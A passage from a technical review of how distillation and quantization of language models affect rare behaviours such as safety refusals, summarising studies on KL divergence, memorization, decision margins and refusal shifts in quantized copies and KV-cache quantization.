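| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |

In the first two rows, the student has nearly stopped giving a reply that the teacher sometimes gives. Forward KL penalizes this more than reverse KL does. Its penalty has no upper limit as the student's probability approaches zero, but it grows slowly, and each further tenfold drop adds only about 0.0023 nats. Reverse KL levels off at 0.001 nats, so the student can delete the reply completely with almost no penalty. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that reverse KL does not account for alternatives that the student never produces.

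In the last two rows the student gives a reply that the teacher almost never gives, which is the more worrying error when the reply is harmful. Reverse KL penalizes this error more. In the earlier example, where a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the reverse KL is 0.00036 nats, about four times the forward KL. Forward KL better protects rare outputs worth keeping, such as an occasional unprompted warning that a question rests on a false premise. Neither direction gives much protection, because all these amounts are spread over a whole reply.

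The choice between forward and reverse KL matters little when the student is already close to its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that the two then have nearly the same gradients, and that both reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly. QAD is probably in this situation, but a much smaller student is not, since it may be unable to match the teacher. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that forward KL trains such a student to reproduce the teacher's entire long tail of improbable tokens, which is hard for a model with limited capacity.

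Zucchet and Linderman also worked out what happens to a student that falls short. When training with forward KL has converged, the average entropies H of the two models satisfy

$$H(\text{student})=H(\text{teacher})+\bar D$$

The student is therefore less certain than its teacher by exactly the remaining divergence. A student trained this way would tend to lose refusals by becoming unsure whether to refuse, as in the example above, rather than by confidently complying. In their language-model experiments, reverse KL instead made students more certain than their teachers. These are averages over all positions, so a student could still become more or less certain about a particular refusal.

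### When training neglects a small term

The calculations so far show that a lost refusal would be hard to detect, but not that training would remove it. The training loss is a sum of terms, each weighted by how common its slice is. If some setting of the student's parameters brings every term to zero, it minimizes the sum however small any slice's share is. A small share slows learning on that slice but doesn't change this optimum.

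Learning to refuse need not be very slow, either. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to the student's score for a token is Q − P. In the example, it is −0.38 at the deciding token, out of a maximum size of 1, so each harmful request in the data pushes the student strongly toward refusing. The 0.3 billion tokens that Xin and colleagues used for one model would make about a million replies of 300 tokens. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about a thousand of those replies would be refusals, which could well be enough to correct the student.

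Dilution therefore causes a loss only when combined with another problem. The student may be too small to hold everything, training may stop too early, updates from common prompts may undo those from rare ones, or the rare prompts may be missing. The evidence for these four problems varies widely.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a model with limited capacity can learn almost nothing from a small share of its pretraining data. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, and its recall improved steadily only above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30 percent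 and about 80 percent of the facts at 40 percent. Longer training did not help at 20 percent, where recall stayed near zero even after the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times.

Gu and colleagues compare a model's use of its limited capacity to packing a knapsack. The model uses capacity wherever it reduces the average loss most. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, storing them reduces the loss less than using that capacity for other data. This threshold is lower for larger models.

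Refusal should take up much less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies, since one general rule covers many requests. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line through two points, which also follows a rule. They also saw a threshold for biographies in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to tiny models. A better reason to doubt that their results apply to refusal is that the biographies were entirely new to these models, while a student chat model can usually refuse before distillation begins.

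*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) gives a simple example of an average hiding such thresholds. On an artificial dataset of many subtasks, the average loss fell smoothly as networks grew, but each subtask went from unlearned to learned quite suddenly.

*Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget* (2026) tests compression directly, though in recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or songs. It reports that in every comparison, cutting a model to 40 dimensions reduced its ability to find relevant rare items by a larger percentage than it reduced its average ranking score. Distilling into a 40-dimensional student always gave a better average ranking score than training a model of that size directly, but it helped with rare items only where the directly trained model was well behind the teacher on them.

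Limited training may cause a model to miss rare behaviors, because rare material can take longer to learn. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that ordinary gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones. Adam, the kind of optimizer that developers normally use for language models, was less affected by this difference in frequency. Standard practice therefore already reduces the problem, at least for rare words.

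Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task with harmful examples mixed in, and tried a uniform KL penalty to keep the model close to its original. A weak penalty failed to preserve refusals, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. These goals conflicted because the training data itself pulled the model away from refusing. In pure distillation, all the targets come from one teacher and cannot contradict each other, so a conflict could arise only because different prompts use the same weights. The experiment does not show that this happens.

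**Missing prompts** are the condition with the most direct evidence from distilled language models. If a slice is absent from the transfer data, the loss doesn't directly train the student on it, so the student can acquire the behavior only by generalizing from other prompts. In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, students that matched their teacher's probabilities on data without the trigger acquired only about a fifth of the teacher's triggered refusals.

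Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest that these conditions together explain why distilled models can become less truthful. Rare behaviors get less supervision, and a small student favors common patterns. They did not test this possible cause, since their experiments concern how to repair a student after distillation.

### How closely students match their teachers

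*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often fall short of a near-perfect match with their teachers even on ordinary inputs, where the pressure to match is greatest. This makes dilution more of a worry. The study worked mainly with image classifiers and measured fidelity by how often student and teacher chose the same label and by the average KL divergence between their predictions.

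A small network for recognizing handwritten digits, distilled into a student with the same architecture using plenty of images, agreed with that student more than 99 percent of the time. A larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes was much harder to copy. Students with the same architecture as this teacher agreed with it on less than 80 percent of new images, even with extra synthetic training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86 percent with the best of many methods for varying the images.

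Some of that agreement did not come from copying. Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from an unrelated teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Two competent classifiers agree on most images because both are right. Likewise, high agreement between two language models on ordinary questions may only show that both answer correctly.

Students the same size as their teachers also failed to match them, so limited capacity could not be the main cause. Stanton and colleagues blamed optimization, meaning that training failed to find a good solution even though one existed. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 78.95 percent of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83.3 percent after 5,000.

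How closely the student matched the teacher depended on its starting weights. Stanton and colleagues started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25 percent or less of the teacher's weights in the blend, training got stuck at a poor solution. With 37.5 percent or more, agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100 percent. QAD starts much closer to the teacher, from the teacher's own weights after rounding, so this result supports the optimistic view for QAD but counts against it for a separately trained student.

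Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help. Agreement on new images was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for students with random starting weights. This limits what we can conclude from subliminal learning, because a shared starting point may let a trait pass from teacher to student without making the student a close copy.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) used three methods to distill Qwen and Llama student models on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the mathematics performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.4 percent, but that of a 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.2 percent. Small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5 percent of one set of simple arithmetic problems.

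Yet Ramesh and colleagues found that students that agreed more with their teachers were not more accurate. On four of six mathematics tests, agreement and accuracy had no significant correlation, and on the other two the correlation was negative. They also counted the word sequences that student and teacher shared in their written reasoning, and this overlap had little connection with accuracy either. Word overlap is a crude measure because the same argument can be worded differently, but a measure based on similarity of meaning gave nearly the same results. A student can therefore score well while reasoning differently from its teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work on language models that high accuracy does not guarantee high agreement with the teacher.

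Fidelity to the teacher seems to matter more when data is scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the student's training data from 2 to 100 percent of the teacher's. On the 100-class photographs, a student trained on a tenth of the data with ordinary labels reached 35.4 percent accuracy, and distillation added 25.5 points. With all the data, it added only 2.1 points. No student agreed perfectly with its teacher, but the students that gained the most agreement also gained the most accuracy. This finding revises the conclusion of Stanton and colleagues that matching the teacher matters little for performance.

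This finding somewhat weakens the dilution argument. A rare slice resembles a small dataset, so the teacher's full probabilities may be especially useful there. The comparison is loose, because Lanzillotta and colleagues made all of the data scarce, so rare examples didn't have to compete with common ones. In their language experiments, distillation also helped a lot when data was scarce, but the distilled students' internal representations were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without distillation. Tu and colleagues saw a similar drift in a language model after QAD.

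### Distillation as a lossy projection

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) generalizes from such findings, arguing that a student can match its teacher's main score without keeping the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Developers often treat a matching score as if it showed that those abilities were kept, which Wang calls the retention assumption. A score captures only one aspect of a model's behavior, so two models with the same score can still behave differently. In this sense, distillation is a "lossy projection" of the teacher.

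To measure what the projection leaves out, Wang defines a separate loss for each capability c:

$$\Delta_c(T,S)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\,d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here T is the teacher, S the student and 𝒟<sub>c</sub> a set of prompts on which the capability matters, such as borderline harmful requests. The function φ<sub>c</sub> records the relevant behavior, for example whether the model refused, and d<sub>c</sub> measures how much the teacher's and student's records differ. A student can match its teacher's main score while this loss is large. The KL on a slice is the case where φ<sub>c</sub> is the next-token distribution and d<sub>c</sub> is the KL divergence.

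Wang lists nine kinds of loss that a main score can miss. In one, a student may keep the teacher's style of refusing but give in more easily to jailbreaks, or draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests in a different place. In another, the student keeps common patterns and drops rare ones. To show how hidden losses can be found, Wang cites a study that tested distilled code models on programs changed in ways that should not have affected the models' answers. In up to 62 percent of cases, the study found differences between student and teacher that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

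The logic is sound, but it shows only that a model can score well and still have lost behaviors. Wang lists problems to check for and doesn't claim that every distilled model has them. The argument is also weaker against full-distribution matching than against benchmark scores. A student that exactly matches the teacher's distribution on a prompt keeps all of the teacher's behavior on that prompt, so only averaging across prompts can hide a loss, as in the slice calculation.

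Wang also accepts that a difference from the teacher need not be harmful. A student may correct the teacher's overconfidence or habit of refusing harmless requests. Wang therefore asks developers to report, in a "Distillation Loss Statement", which differences they found and why they consider them acceptable.

### Memorized text, a loss that is often welcome

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which is a privacy risk when the passages contain personal information. Reproducing any one passage is a rare behavior, since only its opening words trigger it. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this memorization survives distillation in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*.

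They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages and used it as the teacher. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities by forward KL, while the baseline learned to predict the text itself. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, continued with exactly the next 50. Borkar and colleagues repeated the test with two other model families. The figures are percentages of passages memorized:

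| Model family | Distilled student | Baseline of the student's size | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |

The Pythia student memorized less than half as much text as the baseline, but its average loss did not reveal this. On new text, the student's loss was slightly better than the baseline's (2.85 against 2.87 nats). The student reproduced only 18, or 0.9 percent, of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. Almost everything it did memorize was text that was also easy for the baseline.

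The student trained on these passages, so missing prompts do not explain the loss. Capacity does not explain all of it either, because the baseline was no larger than the student, yet both the baseline and the teacher had memorized 696 passages that the student could not reproduce. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Training on the actual text forces a small model to put a high probability on the next word even when its prediction is uncertain, whereas matching a distribution allows a flatter one.

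Their setup probably exaggerates this effect. During distillation they used a temperature of 2, which flattens both models' probabilities, and they found that higher temperatures reduced memorization further. The teacher was nearly certain about the passages it had memorized, so without this flattening, it would have put much more probability on their exact wording.

Training a student on text the teacher had written transferred more of the teacher's memorized passages than training it to match the teacher's probabilities. Both students memorized 0.07 percent of passages overall, but the one trained on the teacher's continuations reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, compared with 18 for the other. Earlier experiments found the reverse for broad traits such as giving bad advice, which transferred more through probabilities than through text. The likely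 reason is that a memorized passage appears word for word in what the teacher writes, while a broad trait may show only in slight changes of probability.

These students matched their teachers poorly on memorized text, which made them safer. The result is one reason to worry about refusals, because a language model trained on the relevant material improved on average and still lost nearly everything that only its teacher had memorized. But one wrong token in 50 is enough to spoil a memorized passage, and learning one passage does little to help with another. Refusals of different harmful requests have much more in common, so each example in the transfer data should help with the others, and students are likely to keep a larger share of their teachers' refusals.

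## The case that each quantized copy changes in its own way

Several researchers who tested quantized copies found no consistent change in refusals. Some models refused less after quantization, some refused more and others barely changed, and copies of the same model differed from one another. The arguments so far, by contrast, predict either that refusals survive compression or that they fade while average performance stays good. On this view, a developer has to test the copy that people will use to learn whether its refusals survived.

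Almost all of this evidence comes from models quantized by ordinary rounding, without a distillation loss, so it applies to compression and average scores but not to training with a KL loss.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

The main evidence comes from Kaya, who compared three chat models with their quantized copies on identical prompts in two settings. In the first, the models replied freely to 400 jailbreak prompts, which Kaya had set aside to check an effect first seen on 200 others. In the second, which was also used in the earlier 8-bit comparison, the models had to continue a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. Refusal is known to be weakest in the second setting, so any erosion should be easiest to see there.

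The table gives the shift in the compliance rate of each 4-bit copy, in percentage points:

| Model | Jailbreak prompts, free reply | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's change of +6.2 points and Llama's of −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy on 13. Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, with only the original complying on 33 prompts and only the copy on 68. Llama's 8-bit copy showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts (−1.3 points), and the 8-bit copies had also shown none in the test where the reply was already begun.

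The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled some of the replies by hand, without knowing which copy wrote them, and estimated a shift of +19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge model had missed many replies that were just starting to comply when they reached the length limit.

Llama's 4-bit copy seems to have become more sensitive to the style of jailbreaks, not better at recognizing harm. It refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5 percent for the original, but refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did.

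Lost capability does not explain the shifts either. Kaya measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's harmless replies. At 4 bits, Llama had the smallest drop of the three models (0.038 nats per token, against 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B) but shifted the most. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, caused a larger drop than the default format in every model, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by only −0.7 points in the setting where the default format changed it by +6.2.

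### Random, mirrored and half-size errors

A 4-bit copy replaces each weight matrix W with W + E, where E is the rounding error. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would make Llama more cautious, in which case the direction is a property of the model. Or perhaps the particular pattern of E matters. Kaya built artificial copies to tell these apart:

- **Random errors.** Three copies shuffled the values of E within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced E with Gaussian noise of the same size. If the model leaned one way under any disturbance, these copies would shift the same way as the real one.
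- **Mirrored error.** This copy used W − E. A model that responded only to the size of the error would shift in the same direction as before.
- **Scaled errors.** These copies used half of E or twice E. If refusals changed only once a model was badly damaged, half of E should do nothing.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, free reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
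| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half-size error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The estimates for random errors averaged close to zero, which is evidence against a general tendency in either model to shift in one direction. The mirrored errors moved the estimates in the opposite direction from the real copy's. Neither mirrored result is distinguishable from zero by itself, but both differ clearly from the real copy's result, so the sign of the error matters as well as its size.

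The result for the half-size error is the most worrying for developers who rely on averages. The error reduced Llama's log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little to show up in a routine check, yet the model complied 5.8 points less often. Refusals can therefore change before general damage becomes visible.

The controls give weaker evidence about how unusual the real rounding error is. Llama's six random copies varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real copy lies less than two standard deviations from their average. The three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. The real rounding error may therefore be no more unusual than the random ones. That would still support the view that each copy changes in its own way, since a different rounding error could have moved the model in the opposite direction.

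The results varied with the rounding method. AWQ and GPTQ both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0), while GPTQ moved Llama by −5.2 points and broke Qwen2.5-3B altogether. Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit format of llama.cpp (a program for running models on personal computers), shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 and +2.5). None of Kaya's measurements predicted which copies would shift, including the measurement of how far a copy's activations had moved along the internal direction associated with refusing.

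All of this evidence comes from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, and the main tests used one greedy reply per prompt. It shows that opposite shifts can happen, but not how often they happen in other models.

### Copies that kept their text quality and refused less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a larger survey, found mostly losses. It tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Six combinations were baselines, 34 were GGUF files (the format llama.cpp uses) at various precisions, and 11 were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies.

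Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if its text quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. The quality measure was BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text by similarity of meaning. Nine combinations qualified, with refusal falling by 12 to 68 points:

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −13.6 (3-bit) |
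| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | none |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | none |
| Phi-2 | not made | −55.5 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | none | −12.3 (2-bit) |

A tenth case, a 2-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B, narrowly missed the quality limit while its refusal rate fell by 11.4 points.

The number of bits cannot be the whole cause, because the results also differ by format. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies met the definition, but only two of the 34 GGUF copies did, and both used fewer than 4 bits. None of the six Q4_K_M copies changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as scored by a judge model.

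Each combination was tested on 468 safety prompts, but these also covered truthfulness and social bias. The reported changes in refusal are all whole multiples of 1/220, so each was apparently measured on 220 prompts. A fall of 12.3 points would then be a net loss of 27 refusals, and a fall of 68.2 points a net loss of 150. If the two rates were independent and near 50 percent, chance could produce a difference of about 9 points. The smallest falls are only slightly larger than that, but the largest are much larger.

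The size of the changes also depends on the labelling. On the judge model's labels, the largest changes were 57 points among AWQ copies and 51 among GPTQ copies, somewhat smaller than in the table. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9 percent. Its labels left all ten classifications unchanged, but no people checked the labels.

"Kept text quality" is also a generous description of the two worst cases, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B, whose BERTScores rose by more than 8 points. Rounding seldom improves a model, so a jump that large suggests that the copies' text was quite different from the original model's. A developer who looked for large changes in either direction would have noticed these two copies, but not the copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose scores moved by less than 1.5 points.

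### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies share one model, Llama-3.2-3B, but their AWQ and GPTQ results for it differ. They tested different copies, with different prompts and judges. Kadadekar made copies with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, and these refused far less than the original. Kaya made copies with mlx-lm, which is Apple-oriented software. Kaya's AWQ copy barely changed, and the GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. Both studies found little change in their Q4_K_M copies.

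They disagree about whether copies usually become less safe. In addition to Kadadekar's seven hidden dangers, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B declined in quality and refused less often, so nine of the 11 copies in these formats became less safe. If each copy were equally likely to become more or less safe, nine or more would become less safe only about 3 percent of the time. But the 11 copies are not independent, because they share six original models and two programs. A problem with either program's settings could have affected many of them at once.

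Other tests suggest that the very large losses are specific to those copies. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, quantized the same Llama-3.2-1B with a different 4-bit method, NF4. Its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell by 0.4 points, compared with more than 60 points for Kadadekar's copies. AWQ and GPTQ do not always cause large losses either. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe replies on a jailbreak test rose by 0.7 and 0.5 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of one model, and fell by 2.6 and 4.6 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of another.

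However, Abbas and colleagues also found some support for a mild general tendency to refuse less after quantization. They tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the refusal rate fell significantly in four of them, by as much as 18.5 points, and rose significantly in none. Part of this was measurement error, because their keyword detector missed some refusals and wrongly counted other replies as refusals. The detector recorded an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points, but after correction against labels from two people, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points.

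### Decision margins

A common account of quantization explains both the scattered changes and a mild tendency toward loss. A model's margin is the gap in score between its preferred answer and the runner-up. Rounding shifts the scores a little, which can reverse a choice when the margin is small but rarely does when it is large. Dutta and colleagues linked flipped answers to small margins in 2024.

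Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chat model or choose its best answer. Given two replies, a reward model prefers the one with the higher score, and the margin m is the difference between the scores. Suppose rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to that difference. The preference then reverses with probability

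$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of zero the chance is 50 percent. It falls to 16 percent at a margin of one σ, 2.3 percent at two and 0.1 percent at three.

Shewale and colleagues made 4-bit copies of eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and method, 89 to 100 percent of the flips fell within two σ of a tie. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in every case. It failed for some chat models used as judges, which reversed fairly clear preferences as well as near-ties. For one judge, it predicted flips in 23.6 percent of comparisons, but 37.6 percent flipped.

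Such changes can nearly cancel out in an average. A 4-bit version of a 1-billion-parameter model scored 88.38 percent on a standard test, compared with 88.41 percent for the original, even though 119 of its 2,985 preferences had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

Near-ties also behave much like coin tosses in other systems. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two language models that fill in several tokens at once. When the margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47 percent of the choices in one model and 51 percent in the other.

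Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed that quantization also shrinks margins in a regular way. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, gives their formula, the new margin is roughly

$$m' \approx c\,m+b$$

with c usually below one. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, report that this fit predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Multiplying a margin by 0.8 cannot reverse its sign, so the flips must come from the offset b or from scatter around the line. Shrinking leaves more decisions within reach of that scatter.

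Adding the shrinkage helped little in reward models, where the noise model with c and b predicted flips better than the simple one in only 17 of 30 cases. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that compression pushed small next-token margins toward a flip about half the time and away from it the other half. That is compatible with Wu and colleagues' account, because shrinking a margin already close to zero barely moves it.

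### From margins to refusals

If this account is right, the requests on which a quantized copy switches between refusing and complying will mostly be ones where the original was nearly undecided. Whether the overall refusal rate rises or falls then depends partly on how many of those requests the original refused.

Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 40 of those refusals and 10 of the 50 compliant replies are close calls. If rounding reverses a fifth of the close calls in each group, the quantized copy loses eight refusals and gains two, so compliance rises from 5.0 to 5.6 percent. Rounding reverses both kinds of close call at the same rate, but compliance rises because more of them were refusals. On prompts where the original complies about half the time, the two kinds of reversal would roughly cancel.

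Shewale and colleagues saw this effect in reward models. Between 68 and 84 percent of their close calls had originally been correct, so more correct decisions than incorrect ones could flip. Each incorrect close call was more likely to flip, which offset part of the difference. The same effect may explain the 4-bit results that Abbas and colleagues found on plain harmful requests. Non-refusal fell slightly in two of their eight models, but all the statistically significant changes were increases.

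Random noise cannot explain every change. On Kaya's 562 harmful requests that did not include the start of a reply, Llama complied with 6.4 percent at full precision and 1.4 percent in the MXFP4 format. Only the original complied on 29 of the requests, and only the copy complied on one. Random noise would have raised compliance, because the original refused far more requests than it complied with. Kaya's mirrored copies also suggest that an error can shift the responses to many prompts in the same direction.

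Whether quantization caused more harmful changes than helpful ones also varied between reward models. Shewale and colleagues gave the models persuasive wrong answers and counted how often quantization made a model start to prefer one. With the NF4 method, one model family had 73 harmful changes and 35 helpful ones, while another had 13 harmful changes and 41 helpful ones.

Close calls don't easily explain Kadadekar's largest losses. A model would have to be almost undecided about most harmful requests for small disturbances to remove two thirds of its refusals. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of image and text classifiers, found that margins predict flips well in copies that keep their accuracy, but not in badly damaged ones, which also reverse confident decisions. The copies of Llama-3.2-1B may be damaged in this sense despite their higher BERTScores. Refusals could also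 be more fragile than other decisions. Kaya cites a workshop paper by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which 4-bit rounding flipped more refusals than expected from random weight noise, and the weakest refusals flipped first.

The changes in quantized copies are still partly predictable. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to make large errors on the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82 in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The original model may therefore largely determine which prompts are vulnerable, with the response to those prompts depending on the particular copy.

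### Refusals when only the cache is quantized

Developers can also save memory without changing the weights. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, so the software that runs the model often stores it with fewer bits.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested what this does to refusals in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance. The point at which refusals collapsed varied enormously:

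| Model | Refusals lost at higher precision | Refusals lost at lower precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% at 8 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.7% at 3 bits | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits | 91.8% at 2 bits |

An ordinary quality check would have caught some of these failures. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was already 1,803 times the original's at 6 bits. Mistral-7B's failure would have been harder to catch, because with a 4-bit cache its perplexity rose by only 3 percent even though it lost 15.2 percent of its refusals.

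That last figure counts only the refusals that Mistral-7B lost. Losing 15.2 percent of its refusals means it newly complied with about 9.6 percent of all prompts. But its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, from 63.1 to 61.9 percent, so it must also have started refusing prompts it had previously answered, about 8.4 percent of all prompts. In total, it switched between refusing and answering on about 18 percent of prompts. This is good evidence that the model changed, but weak evidence that it became less safe overall.

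Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to which channels their refusals depend on. Simple quantizers use one scale for a whole layer, and the few channels with the largest values set that scale, so channels with small values get only a handful of distinct levels. This badly damages refusals that depend on the small-valued channels, and giving each channel its own scale repairs much of the damage. Separate scales help little when refusals depend on the large-valued channels.

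The cache format also mattered. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1 percent with another. Kaya's reassuring 8-bit results for weights therefore do not apply to the cache.

At 2 bits, models from several families had severe losses, which goes beyond differences between copies. Even then, greater compliance was only part of the change. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate for safe requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent.

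### Larger models and distilled copies

Larger models seem to change less when quantized, but not reliably. In one family of reward models, NF4 changed 6.8 percent of preferences at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.2 percent at 8 billion. The larger models had fewer preferences that were close relative to the noise. With a 4-bit cache, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small kept its refusals better than Mistral-7B did. But Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4 percent of its refusals with a 2-bit cache.

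Blagojevich and Sunderland tested models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose from a fixed list of options, such as whether an agent should use a tool. NVFP4, the format Nvidia uses for QAD, changed 5.8 percent of the smaller model's decisions and 5.7 percent of the larger one's. Restarting the server or switching software changed less than 1 percent. The larger model's Q4_K_M copy got a net six fewer questions right out of 31,275, although 436 answers had become worse. The tests show that flips persist in larger models, but they included no harmful requests, so they don't measure changes in refusals.

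None of those NVFP4 copies had gone through QAD. Xin and colleagues released their QAD models publicly but judged them by recovered accuracy. Other developers measure how closely a copy matches the original, but only on average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing several rounding recipes for one NVFP4 release, mainly by average KL and how often the most likely token stayed the same over 2.1 million tokens of agent work.

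Felicio's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much a QAD copy would still change. In copies of 19 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the share of positions where the likeliest token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL:

$$\text{flip rate}\approx \kappa\sqrt{D(P\|Q)}$$

The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. Halving the flips would require reducing the KL to about a quarter of its value. In one family of models, quantization-aware training reduced the KL to 29–57 percent of its level under plain rounding, but reduced the flips only to 55–77 percent.

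Felicio did not test distillation, but if the same relation holds for the QAD copy, with a KL of 0.004 nats per token, the likeliest token would change at about 0.8 to 3.6 percent of positions, or roughly 2 to 11 times in a 300-token reply. The QAT copy, with a KL nearly 80 times larger, would have about nine times as many changes. QAD should therefore change far fewer tokens than QAT, mostly where the original model's top candidates were almost equally likely, but still enough to reword many long replies.

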